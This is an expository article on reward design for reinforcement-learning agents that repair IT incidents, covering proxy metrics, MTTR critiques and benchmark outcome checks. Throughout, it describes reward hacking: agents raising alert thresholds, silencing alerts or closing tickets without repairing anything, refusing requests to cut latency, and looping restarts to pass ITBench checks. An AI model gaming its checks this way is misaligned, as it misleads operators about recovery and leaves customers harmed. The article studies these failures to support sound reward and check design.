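# Reward design for reinforcement-learning agents that repair IT systems

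## Incident repair as a problem an agent can learn

An incident is an unplanned fault or slowdown in a computing service that needs a response. For example, a disk may fill up, a new version of a program may contain a bug, or more customers may arrive than the machines can serve. In Google's *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues call outages inevitable in any sufficiently complex system. A remediation is an action meant to end an incident, whether it removes the cause or only the symptoms. Engineers have long carried out remediations by hand or through scripts that follow fixed rules. Reinforcement learning is another way to arrive at the rules. A program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and learns to prefer the actions that score well. People decide how the reward is calculated, and if they choose badly, the agent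 will learn bad repairs, however good the learning algorithm is.

### From alert to confirmation

Engineers observe a running system through its telemetry, which consists of metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (records of the path that one request took through several services). A team usually sets a target for these measurements, called a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds. When a measurement crosses a threshold, monitoring software raises an alert and pages the engineer on call.

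Alerts can miss real faults and raise false alarms. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google runs its production systems, notes that alerting rules tend to accumulate in reaction to past failures, so they can miss a new kind of fault. The launch of a new feature can also look like a failure.

Next, the engineer diagnoses the problem by forming a hypothesis about the cause and looking for evidence. Google has automated some of this work with a system that intercepts an alert before a human sees it. In about two minutes, the system queries monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes, maps of service dependencies, and similar past incidents. A human responder would check much the same sources, but more slowly. Many teams also keep written procedures for familiar kinds of incident, called runbooks (or playbooks at Google).

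Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of an incident* distinguishes repairs that mitigate a problem, by reducing its impact or scope, from those that fix it, which must end the impact indefinitely. Undoing the change that triggered the incident can count as a fix. A responder with no safe repair available can escalate, which for an automated agent means handing the incident to a human engineer.

A test called the outcome check must then confirm that the incident is over. Microsoft's Autopilot, a data-centre management system that Luo (2011) describes in *Cost-Based Automatic Recovery Policy in Data Centers*, has a simple one. Programs called watchdogs probe each server and report errors. After any repair, the server goes on probation. If no error appears within a set period, Autopilot marks the server healthy. Otherwise, it marks the server as failed again and escalates through a series of repairs: do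 nothing, reboot, re-image (wipe the disk and reinstall everything), and finally call an operator.

Repair actions differ greatly in how long they take. In *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, Shani and Meek put a service restart at 5 seconds, a reboot at about 10 minutes and a re-image at about 2 hours, and they cite an estimate of two weeks for a technician to repair the machine. They also warn that watchdogs sometimes report errors on working machines and report broken ones as healthy.

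A hand-made ladder performs reasonably well, but nobody has optimised it. Its designer had to guess how often to retry each repair and where to start for a given error message. The ladder also assumes that a higher rung repairs everything a lower one would and takes longer, but Luo notes that either assumption can fail. For example, re-imaging a virtual machine can be as quick as rebooting it and fix more faults. Data centres keep logs of what their repair systems did and what happened next, so a program might be able to learn a better rule from them.

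### States, actions and rewards

Autopilot's ladder is already a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues (2009) write out Microsoft's repair rules in this form in *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*. Under these rules, a machine on probation gets no action, and a machine that has rebooted once gets another reboot. A reinforcement-learning agent uses the same kind of policy but learns which action to take for each observation.

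The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) defines it by five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the system can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. r is the reward for that step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

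"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the system got there. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can include the relevant history in the state. For example, Goldszmidt and colleagues have a state called "rebooted once".

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) specifies these parts for a test application made of 41 small services. The state holds the diagnosed cause and the confidence in it, a summary of the affected services, and unusual readings in the telemetry. It also holds operational context, meaning facts about an incident beyond its performance metrics, which here are the load on the on-call engineers, the time of day and the service's importance to the business. The agent can choose among 12 repairs, or it can escalate, wait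 for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

In Dai and colleagues' model, the reward is +1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and −κ if the action fails or makes things worse. They call that last outcome a false remediation, and the designer sets the size of its penalty, κ.

An agent in a Markov decision process maximises its expected return, the discounted sum of all the rewards from now on:

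G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count toward the return. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return if γ = 0.9, but only about 0.001 if γ = 0.5. A step may last five seconds in one system and two hours in another, so γ is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step. Work on repair often minimises a cost, such as minutes of downtime, which is the same as maximising a reward equal to the negative of that cost.

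During an incident, the agent rarely sees the system's true state. It sees an error message, which several different faults can produce. Shani and Meek therefore use a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible fault and updates these probabilities as repairs succeed or fail.

### One choice or a sequence of choices

Some designers use a simpler model, the contextual bandit, in which the agent observes a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The model ignores how the action affects later situations. *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) takes this approach to repairing scheduled jobs that move data between systems. Its agent looks at the type of failure, the risk, the number of retries so far and the condition of the data. It then chooses whether to retry the job, convert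 the data to the expected format, roll back, quarantine the output, escalate, or just log the problem.

A learned table is appealing because an engineer can open it and see which action scored highest and by how much. On Benzon's synthetic benchmark, though, the learned policy only matched the success rate of a hand-written one, which beat random choice by about 16 percentage points. There are so few distinct situations that a person can fill in the table.

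A one-step model also has no way to value an action that only pays off through the next one. Littman, Ravi and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair*, give a small case that a reader can check by hand. A computer has lost its network connection through fault A (probability 0.25) or fault B (probability 0.75). Asking the network for a new address cures A in 2.5 seconds; under B it fails after 1 second. A more thorough repair cures either fault in 20 seconds. There is also a test that takes 0.05 seconds and shows which fault is present, but repairs nothing. Three plans are worth comparing:

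- Start with the thorough repair: 20 seconds.
- Try the quick repair, then the thorough one if it fails: 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × (1 + 20) = 16.375 seconds.
- Run the test, then the repair that fits: 0.05 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 20 = 15.675 seconds.

The best available plan begins with the test, even though the test would seem only to waste 0.05 seconds if it were scored on its own.

A repair agent needs memory as well as foresight. Shani and Meek simulated machines with four kinds of error and learned policies from 10,000 logged repair sessions. The hand-made escalation policy that generated the logs had an average cost of 221.6 units per recovery. A learned policy that reacted only to the latest message did worse, at 239.5. Letting it use the last three steps reduced the average to 163.6, and the full model, which treats faults as hidden, reached 141.5. The researchers wrote the simulation's rules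 themselves, so the size of the gains may not carry over to a real data centre. The reactive policy's problem would carry over, because an agent that cannot remember which repairs it has tried will repeat them.

Designers can also mix the two approaches. Dai and colleagues model the choice of repair as a sequence and use a contextual bandit to decide whether to execute the chosen repair or call a human.

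### The first experiments

In 2004, Littman and colleagues published both a theoretical treatment and a test on a live network connection. They gave the agent twelve tests and three repairs to use on a Windows XP machine, and wrote a second program, the "breaker", which damaged the network settings in one of seven ways about every two minutes. The agent's goal was to minimise the time until the connection worked again. After 95 repair episodes it had learned a sensible decision tree. It pinged the gateway first, and asked for a new network address only when three tests had failed. In most other branches it tried the quicker of the two remaining repairs before the slower one. In two branches it went straight to the slower repair, which the researchers attributed to the agent not having tried the quicker one often enough there to learn that it was worth trying.

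Exploration that would be harmless on a test machine can disrupt service to customers on a live system. Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, avoided this problem by training the agent offline, on recorded data. Their prototype at IBM divided eight servers among three applications every five seconds. The reward was the revenue due under each application's service contract, so slow responses incurred penalties. A conventional queueing model ran the system while they collected data, and the policy they trained on those data then earned 10.0% to 11.9% more than the best queueing model. When they made each reassigned server sit idle for 4.5 seconds, the advantage grew to between 16.4% and 27.9%, because the queueing model kept moving servers back and forth, while the learned policy, whose state included the previous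 allocation, changed allocations less. Later work addressed repair itself. Zhu and Yuan (2007), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery*, applied the method to recovery from errors, and work on repair policies by Goldszmidt and colleagues and by Shani and Meek followed in 2009.

### Three kinds of agent

IBM's server allocator and Littman's network repairer began two separate lines of work, and language models have since added a third. The three kinds of agent act on different scales and get their results after different delays, and both differences matter for reward design.

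**Capacity controllers** adjust how much computing power a service has. They typically add one replica (a running copy of the service), remove one, or leave the number unchanged. They act repeatedly, whether or not there is an incident, and the effect of each action appears within seconds or minutes. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many machines, does this by default with a rule that compares one measure of utilisation with a threshold. Researchers have tried for over a decade to replace such rules with learned policies, but Khilji and colleagues report that none is in production use at scale. A capacity controller can end an incident caused by too much demand, but it cannot fix a bug.

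**Repair selectors**, including the agents of Littman, Benzon and Dai, pick from a fixed list of repairs. The list limits both the damage the agent can do and the faults it can fix. *NENYA*, a system built for the databases behind Microsoft 365, is also a repair selector. Its designers objected to the common practice of having one model predict failures and a separate bandit or engineer pick the response, because one of the two stages then often ignores the cost of the response.

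Some systems learn to choose repairs without a reward. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that prescribes repairs for machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each. After many hours of tests, a neural network predicts which parts are faulty, and a technician follows a fixed plan for each type of part. For a processor, the plan is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. The network learned from human experts' labels, so this is ordinary supervised learning. In a live comparison on Google's own TPU chips, the system cut mean repair time by 16.1% relative to the hand-written rules it replaced.

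Wen and colleagues describe a second method that comes closer to reinforcement learning. It estimates from past repair sequences how likely each action is to make the next test pass, and it considers only actions that technicians have tended to take in similar cases. The live result is good evidence that learned repair can work in production, but it came from the first method, so it provides little evidence about learning from rewards.

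Language-model agents investigate an incident and write the repair themselves. An action can be a search through the logs, a command or a change to a configuration file, so nobody can list all the possible actions in advance. One attempt may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it worked.

Google already uses such agents in its operations, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade their independence on a scale that starts at 0 for fully manual work. At level 1, the agent investigates and suggests repairs, and a human does the rest. At level 2, the agent can also carry out a plan once a human has approved it. A level 3 agent acts alone, but only in well-defined cases. A level 4 agent handles the whole incident and changes its plan if the first repair fails or does damage. Google also reconstructs, step by step, what human responders did in past incidents from their chat messages,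 notes and typed commands, and uses these records to train and evaluate its agents.

### A leaking checkout service

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service with a memory leak, which means the service keeps taking up memory without freeing it. As memory runs short, the service slows down. Engineers often track such slowdowns by the slowest-1% latency, the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. It has reached 2,400 milliseconds, and an alert fires. The agent has five possible actions. All figures in this example are invented.

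| Action | Time to recovery | How long the recovery lasts | Slowest-1% latency an hour later | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 2 minutes | Leak returns every 6 hours | 180 ms | None |
| Double the replicas | 3 minutes | Leak returns every 12 hours | 120 ms | One extra unit of compute per hour |
| Roll back the release | 10 minutes | Permanent | 180 ms | None |
| Escalate to an engineer | 30 minutes | Permanent | 180 ms | The engineer's time |
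| Raise the alert threshold | No recovery; the alert clears at once | Not applicable | 2,400 ms | None |

A restart empties the memory but leaves the faulty code in place, so the leak starts again. Doubling the replicas halves the requests each one handles, so each leaks half as fast and users get faster responses than before the incident. Rolling back restores the previous version, which doesn't have the leak. Raising the threshold changes only the monitoring rule, so customers at the checkout wait just as long.

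An action works the same way every time. The twentieth restart, like the first, takes 2 minutes, and its effect lasts 6 hours.

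## Choosing what to measure, and what performance metrics leave out

The designer of a repair agent wants incidents to end without new harm, but no instrument measures that directly. The reward therefore has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that substitutes for that outcome. Monitoring and ticketing systems already produce many candidates. Seven are common, and an agent can improve any of them with an action that no sensible engineer would approve.

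### Seven common signals

Latency is the time between a request and its reply. Monitoring software usually reports it as a percentile over a few minutes, such as the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. It reflects how long customers wait, and it often worsens before anything breaks. Some teams compute it over every request that got a reply, including an error. An agent rewarded for low latency can then increase its reward by rejecting customers' requests, because an error returned in 5 milliseconds counts as a fast reply.

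Error rate is the number of failed requests divided by the total number of requests. An agent can lower it by extending the time limit after which a request counts as failed, so that a customer who used to see an error after 5 seconds now waits a minute. An agent can also lower latency by quickly refusing requests. It makes sense to use both metrics, because latency would reveal the longer waits and the error rate would reveal the refusals. Neither covers customers whose requests never reach the service, since those requests are not counted.

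Utilisation is the share of memory, processor time or some other resource that is in use. It is easy to sample, but it doesn't show how well the service works for customers. An agent rewarded for low utilisation will add machines that nobody needs, and a crashed service, which uses almost nothing, gets an excellent score. Rewarding high utilisation instead leads the agent to remove replicas until the service has no spare capacity for a surge in demand.

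SLO violations reflect human judgement more directly, because someone had to decide how much trouble was acceptable. Teams often count violations against an error budget, the amount of failure that the target permits. In a guide, the software vendor Nobl9 computes the budget as (1 − target) × period. A 99.9% target over 30 days allows 0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes of downtime, and an outage of 32 minutes uses about 74% of that.

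An SLO's pass-or-fail threshold causes problems in a reward. If the limit is 300 milliseconds, a reply after 310 milliseconds and a reply after 30 seconds count as equally bad, so an agent can gain by abandoning requests that are already late and giving the capacity to requests that can still meet the limit. If one SLO covers the whole online shop, the agent may take capacity from a few hundred checkouts to speed up many thousands of product pictures.

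The other three signals come from the process of handling incidents. An alert clears when the condition that raised it no longer holds, which gives a yes-or-no answer within minutes. Google's incident agent, AI Operator, uses this as a stopping rule. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the agent waits for a set period after a repair, then finishes if the alert has cleared or investigates again if the incident continues. This is reasonable as long as the agent cannot change the monitoring, because an agent that can edit or silence the alerting rule can clear the alert without repairing anything.

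A closed ticket means that a person or program has marked the incident as finished in a tracking system. This signal can reflect knowledge that no metric captures if an engineer closes the ticket after a proper check, but it is useless if the agent has permission to close tickets. Human records are also imprecise. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, draws on the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of almost 10,000 public incident reports, and calls the recorded durations "grey data". People or programs each use their own rule to decide when an incident began and ended, and they may never correct the record.

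Time to recovery runs from the start of an incident until service is back. Its average over many incidents is the mean time to recovery, or MTTR, which many companies already report. The "R" has at least four readings, as Brown (2026), in *What is MTTR?*, explains:

- *Repair* counts only the time spent fixing the fault.
- *Respond* runs from the alert until somebody starts work.
- *Recovery* runs from the start of the incident until service is restored.
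- *Resolve* runs from the start of the incident until the underlying cause is gone.

The choice matters a great deal for a reward. Restarting the leaking checkout service achieves recovery in 2 minutes, but it never achieves resolution.

### Three rewards and three different repairs

Suppose the shop trains three agents on the checkout leak, each with a different reward. The first loses a point for every minute the alert stays on. The second loses a point for every minute until customers get normal service again, up to 60 points. The third loses a point for every millisecond of latency in the slowest 1% of requests, measured an hour after it acts. The alert clears when the service recovers, but an agent can also clear it without fixing the service by raising the alert threshold.

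| Action | Reward for clearing the alert | Reward for fast recovery | Reward for low latency an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | −2 | **−2** | −180 |
| Double the replicas | −3 | −3 | **−120** |
| Roll back the release | −10 | −10 | −180 |
| Escalate to an engineer | −30 | −30 | −180 |
| Raise the alert threshold | **0** | −60 | −2,400 |

The agent rewarded for clearing the alert raises the alert threshold, the one rewarded for fast recovery restarts the service, and the one rewarded for low latency doubles the replicas. All three have correctly learned to maximize their rewards, so a better algorithm or more training data would only lead them to make the same choices more reliably.

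Some of these choices are worse than others. Raising the threshold helps nobody, while a restart gives customers six hours of good service. The extra replicas also help, but customers may not notice their 60-millisecond advantage, since 180 milliseconds is already well inside a 300-millisecond target. The reward also leaves out the extra compute, so the agent treats it as free.

Most engineers would roll back the release, but none of the three agents does. An error budget over 30 days would favour the rollback. If every minute before recovery counts as downtime and the agent repeats its chosen action whenever the leak returns, restarting the service causes about 120 outages of 2 minutes, or 240 minutes in total, more than five times the 43.2-minute budget. Doubling the replicas causes about 180 minutes of downtime, escalation 30 and the rollback 10. Restarting the service still has an MTTR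 of 2 minutes, the lowest of any action that restores service.

Given the facts so far, downtime over a month is a good reward for this incident, though how long to keep measuring is a separate design problem.

### A fact that no performance metric contains

If the faulty release also closed a security hole that attackers are trying to exploit, rolling back to the previous version reopens it. The rollback still looks perfect on every performance metric, because latency falls to 180 milliseconds, memory use returns to normal, the alert clears and the leak never comes back, but the attackers can get in. Escalating to an engineer is now the better choice, although it takes 20 minutes longer, because the engineer would repair the leak and keep the security fix.

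Google's engineers expect such cases to become more common. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an "Intervening Pull Request Problem", in which AI tools help developers submit dozens of changes in quick succession, so returning to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches made since. They recommend narrower repairs, such as switching off the faulty feature or generating a patch for it.

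The contents of a release are one piece of operational context. Google's real-time risk evaluation system considers others before an agent acts: deployments in progress, the remaining error budget, other active incidents and the time of day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means removing a group of machines from the load balancer so that they no longer receive traffic. This may carry little risk in normal conditions but a high risk during a regional peak.

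Suppose a region has three equal cells, each running at 50% of capacity. If an agent drains a faulty cell, the other two take over its traffic and run at 75%. At the evening peak, each cell runs at 80%, and draining one would push the others to 120%. The faulty cell's telemetry could be identical in both cases, so an agent that looks only at that cell can't tell a safe repair from one that takes down the region.

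Google uses this evaluation to check proposed actions. If an agent asks to act alone and the risk score is high, the system sends the request to a human for approval. This check works even if the agent has learned nothing about regional peaks. A designer who wants the agent to learn about them has to put the information in two places.

### Seeing the context and having a reason to use it

Context can be missing from the agent's observations or from its reward. These defects need different fixes, though people often describe both as "the agent lacks context". An agent cannot adapt its actions to a fact it cannot observe, and even when it can observe the fact, it has no reason to adapt if the reward ignores it.

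Suppose that, in the checkout example, one faulty release in ten contains an urgent security fix, and the shop considers reopening a security hole as bad as 500 minutes of downtime. To keep the arithmetic short, the agents can use only the two permanent repairs, a rollback with 10 minutes of downtime or an escalation with 30. The table gives each agent's behaviour and, in brackets, its true average score, which includes the security damage even if the agent's own reward did not.

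| | Reward counts downtime only | Reward also subtracts 500 for reopening a hole |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cannot see what the release contains** | Always rolls back (−60) | Always escalates (−30) |
| **Agent can see what the release contains** | Always rolls back (−60) | Rolls back nine times in ten, escalates once (−12) |

If the reward depends only on downtime, an agent gains nothing from reading the release notes. A rollback earns −10 whether or not the release contains a security fix, so the agent still prefers it to the alternative, which earns −30. The shop has paid to connect its change log to the agent, but the agent behaves as it did before.

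With the penalty but without the release notes, the agent can only compare the average reward of each action. A rollback now averages −10 − 0.1 × 500 = −60, so the agent escalates every time, including the nine cases in ten where a rollback would have been fine. If only one release in fifty contained a security fix, a rollback would average −20. The agent would then always roll back, reopening the security hole whenever the release had fixed one. The two actions have equal average rewards when one release in 25 contains a fix, since −10 − 0.04 × 500 = −30, the reward for escalating. Raising the penalty changes that threshold, but the agent still can't distinguish the two kinds of release.

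In practice, an agent without the release notes might learn a related clue, such as that urgent security fixes tend to go out at odd hours. That helps until the release schedule changes. A language model may also be less likely to remove a security patch because of its general training, even if its reward for repairs doesn't account for security. Further training on that reward would not reinforce this tendency and could weaken it.

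The microservice repair agent of Dai and colleagues observes operational context, but its reward depends only on whether the repair worked. An escalation receives a reward of 0 whether the engineer on call is idle or already handling three other incidents, and a failed repair receives the same penalty on a critical service as on a trivial one. The component that decides when to call a human takes on-call load and the service's importance as inputs, but its training labels also record only whether an executed repair succeeded or failed. The agent can still use context to predict which repairs will work, but not to learn that some failures matter more than others. Their experiment counts an incident as resolved if the metrics recover within 60 seconds, so a rollback that reopened a security hole could receive the full reward of +1.

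The two kinds of information also have different deadlines. The agent needs the release notes before it acts, perhaps within a minute of the alert. The reward can use a security review completed a week later, provided the result arrives before training. So a designer can often base the reward on more context than the agent has when it acts. As the checkout table shows, an agent that lacks this extra context must either take the risk every time or avoid it every time.

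### The case against mean time to recovery

MTTR has drawn more criticism than any other signal in the catalogue, mostly as a measure of whether a company is getting better at handling incidents. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at Datadog, warn that companies judge programmes and reward employees using metrics such as MTTR and raw incident counts, which lead to false conclusions and perverse incentives. An agent trained to minimise MTTR would face the same incentives.

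Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* traces the measure to manufacturing. On a production line, the same part breaks repeatedly and takes a predictable time to fix. Software incidents vary much more. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that just over half of the incidents in an early version of the VOID were over within two hours, but a long tail lasted far longer. One entry lasted 116 hours because a company was updating some logs, and Nash says the company wasn't very worried about it.

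An average over such data can be far from the length of any actual incident. Brown gives the example of three incidents that last 45, 20 and 250 minutes, for an MTTR of 105 minutes. MTTR also gets worse when a team prevents its short incidents. Preventing the first two here would have raised it to 250 minutes. For the same reason, restarting the checkout scores better than repairing it, since every restart adds another short incident and lowers the average.

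The best-known statistical attack comes from Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report from Google. It uses real incident durations from three companies, and conference slides by Nash (2022) give the sample sizes as 798, 350 and 2,186. The simulation goes as follows:

1. Draw two random groups of incidents from one company's data.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that really worked.
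3. Compute the mean duration of each group and compare them.
4. Repeat many times, and see how often the comparison reveals the improvement.

The differences in MTTR varied so widely that the mean could not reliably reveal the improvement, and it sometimes showed an improvement when nothing had changed. With a good measure, the differences would have clustered around 10%. The median and the 95th percentile did not work well either. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and about a third of the time, the group with the shortened incidents had the longer mean.

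In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff fits a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve) to figures for one of the three companies. Half of the incidents in this model end within 70 minutes, and 5% last more than about nine hours. The mean is roughly 153 minutes and the standard deviation is 297. With 100 incidents in each group, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 40 minutes, while a true 10% improvement shortens the mean by only 15 minutes. The improved group will therefore have the longer mean duration about 35% of the time, which is close to what Nash found in real data.

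Another objection is that duration is a poor guide to harm. On a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at the SREcon conference, Colette Alexander, president of the Resilience in Software Foundation, complained that a keynote had brought MTTR back. She argued that one incident can last three weeks and hardly affect a business, while another does great damage in ten minutes. Similarly, Nash found no correlation between duration and severity across the roughly 7,000 incidents in her data, apart from tiny effects at two companies.

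I would not read too much into that last result when designing a reward, but the reasons have to do with what it compares.

Nash compared different incidents, and companies tend to put more people on severe incidents, which shortens them. But a repair agent chooses between actions within a single incident, where a longer outage is nearly always worse.

How much worse depends on how customers meet the outage. Brooker (2026) points out that long outages catch more customers than short ones, so a customer's average experience differs from the company's average. If X is the duration of an outage, the average wait for a customer who arrives during one is

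E[X²] / (2E[X]) = ½ (E[X] + Var(X)/E[X]).

If all outages were equally long, customers who encountered one would wait for half its length on average. Variation in outage length makes the average wait longer. In Benninghoff's model, the average customer who encounters an outage waits about 365 minutes, although the MTTR is 153 minutes.

This suggests penalising the total time customers spend waiting instead of downtime. If customers arrive at a steady rate and wait until service returns, an outage of length T affects a number of customers proportional to T, and they wait T/2 on average, so total waiting grows with T². In Brown's example, the 250-minute incident accounts for 79% of the downtime but 96% of the waiting. An agent penalised for total waiting would put much more weight on avoiding rare, very long outages than one penalised for each minute of downtime.

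### What defenders of the metric answer

Benninghoff agrees that companies should stop using the mean, but considers it a mistake to throw away duration data altogether. His alternative is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives extreme values less weight. He simulated how often a standard statistical test on those logarithms would detect a real improvement:

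| Incidents in each group | True reduction in duration | How often the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

At 100 incidents a year, a company would need 80 years to confirm a 10% improvement, 40 before the change and 40 after. It could confirm a 50% improvement in two years. These figures assume that incident durations are lognormal, which the VOID's researchers found was true for some organisations but not others. *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about power laws, considers durations with a much heavier tail, where a few extreme incidents can dominate any average. Benninghoff's sample sizes could be too small for a company with such data.

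Brown argues that MTTR is a useful coarse signal if a company splits it by severity, reports it with the median and the number of incidents, and judges it over quarters instead of weeks. A narrower definition also helps. In 2023 DORA, a research programme on software delivery, replaced its "time to restore service" metric with the time to recover from a failed deployment, so every incident it measures has the same kind of starting point.

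Google still reports a similar metric, mean time to mitigate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident with a 10% reduction, and automated investigation dashboards with about 44%. They say that Google's scale makes its A/B tests, which compare incidents with and without a tool, statistically rigorous enough. That is consistent with Davidovič's argument, because the noise shrinks as the number of incidents grows, and few other companies have enough incidents to measure a 10% change this way.

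The statistical objection to time to recovery is weaker when the metric is used as a training reward. A simulator can replay the same memory leak thousands of times, and comparing a restart with a rollback on one fault involves far less variation than comparing one year's mix of incidents with another's. That variation is a problem again when a company judges the trained agent by comparing MTTR before and after deployment. More simulated data also can't correct for the harm that recovery time doesn't measure, so an agent rewarded only for fast recovery would still restart the leaking checkout service every six hours, even after training on a million simulated leaks.

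## Checking that the incident is really over

Every reward in the checkout example depends on knowing whether the service has recovered. During training, a program uses the outcome check to decide this thousands of times. The simplest reward based on this check is 1 when an attempt passes and 0 when it fails. The agent then learns to pass the check, even when the check is wrong.

### How errors in a check affect learning

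Suppose a repair really ends the incident with probability q. The check wrongly passes a failed repair with probability α (alpha) and wrongly rejects a successful one with probability β (beta). The average reward for that repair is

q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α = α + (1 − α − β)q.

If α and β are the same for every repair and add up to less than 1, better repairs still earn more on average. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a repair that works 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.73, and one that works half the time earns 0.45. The errors shrink the gap from 0.40 to 0.28, so the agent needs more attempts to learn which repair is better.

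Errors are much worse when they depend on the action. If the check only measures how fast the checkout responds an hour later, it passes every restart, although no restart removes the leak. The probability α of passing a failed repair is then 1 for restarts, and more training will not average the error out. Which repairs a check gets wrong therefore matters more than how often it is wrong.

A check's results must also vary between attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common way to train language models, the trainer runs several attempts at a task and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If all of them pass or all of them fail, the agent learns nothing from them. If each of eight attempts has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail about 66% of the time.

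### A test of the disturbed metric

The easiest incident to check is one that the designer caused. MicroRemed, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-REME*, describe, breaks a running application on purpose and tests whether a language model can repair it. One round goes as follows:

1. The benchmark starts a real application made of many small services.
2. It disturbs one service in one of seven ways: overloading its processor, memory or disk, delaying or dropping its network traffic, crashing it, or corrupting its configuration.
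3. The language model receives a report that names the affected service and the type of failure.
4. The model writes a playbook for Ansible, a tool that runs scripted changes across many machines, and the benchmark executes it.
5. A status test checks whether that particular failure is gone.
6. The benchmark restores the application for the next round.

The result of step 5 can serve directly as a reward, and Zhang and colleagues use feedback from real repairs to train their model, E2E-REME. The status test is deliberately narrow. If the benchmark overloaded service A's processor, for example, the test inspects only service A's processor metrics. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the test 100% accurate, whereas general anomaly detection has to infer from a mass of data whether anything is wrong.

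That is plausible for the injected fault, but it doesn't cover side effects. Suppose a playbook limits service A to a tenth of a processor. A's processor use falls and the test passes, while customers' requests pile up in a queue. A playbook that moves A's traffic to service B and overloads B would also pass. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of the task requires a repair that returns the system to its normal state, a much broader condition than one normal reading.

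In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to how such benchmarks create faults. MicroRemed uses Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as a busy processor or lost network packets. No defect causes these symptoms, so the only real cure is to stop the tool. An agent in this setting could learn to suppress symptoms but not to find and remove a cause. Clark and colleagues apply this criticism to all of MicroRemed's faults, but it doesn't seem to fit the configuration faults. The benchmark creates those by editing files or settings, which leaves a real defect for the agent to correct.

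### A test of the whole system

Clark and colleagues built SREGym, a benchmark of 90 problems. Each problem consists of a running system, tools for the agent, one or more faults, and two checks. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and submits again, which triggers the check on the repair.

This check passes only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. It measures health by the share of users' requests that succeed and by the state of the application's processes and the Kubernetes cluster. Each requirement rules out bad repairs that the other would allow. Restarting the leaking checkout service would restore its health for six hours but leave the fault in place. Deleting the service would remove the fault but make users' requests fail.

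Clark and colleagues drew several of their rules from mistakes in earlier benchmarks. ITBench, a benchmark for IT automation, relied on alerts to judge repairs, and an agent could pass 8 of its 18 repair problems by restarting services in a loop until the alert cleared. SREGym's repair check therefore queries the running system instead of relying on alerts. For self-sustaining failures, the check has to keep monitoring the system after it appears to recover, because the failure can return.

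A wider test also has more chances to reject a good repair. In some runs, SREGym adds "noise", brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a burst of network delay. It starts two every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes. A single reading taken at a random moment would coincide with a disturbance at least 40% of the time. Designers can reduce false rejections by taking several readings or by ignoring disturbances they scheduled themselves.

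Writing the checks is the larger burden, because each problem needs its own. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations of one fault and one component, and their 90 problems cover 2.5% of them. They suggest using the rest as training episodes for reinforcement learning. That would require generating reliable checks as easily as SREGym generates faults.

On a real system, nobody knows the fault in advance, so a designer can usually copy only the health requirement. ResolveAI, which sells agents for on-call work, takes this approach. According to an announcement in Business News This Week, its agent compares the system with its normal baseline after a repair and keeps monitoring it until the recovery holds.

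### A language model that grades the diagnosis

Two correct diagnoses can use entirely different words. Some earlier benchmarks required the agent to match a fixed label for the faulty service or the cause, and Clark and colleagues found that these benchmarks often marked correct answers as wrong. SREGym instead gives a language model the true cause, the agent's diagnosis and nine yes-or-no questions grouped into three dimensions.

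| Dimension | Questions about the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Fault localisation | Does it name the component where the fault began? Does it separate that component from others that failed as a consequence? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
| Fault characterisation | Does it identify what went wrong, such as a wrong network port? Does it give concrete details, such as the port number? Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
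| Failure scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? Does it include every component that contributed or suffered? Does it describe the symptoms correctly? |

Each of the three dimensions has three yes-or-no questions, and its score is the share answered "yes". The overall score S is the average of the three dimension scores. A diagnosis passes if S ≥ 7/9, which means at least seven of the nine answers must be "yes".

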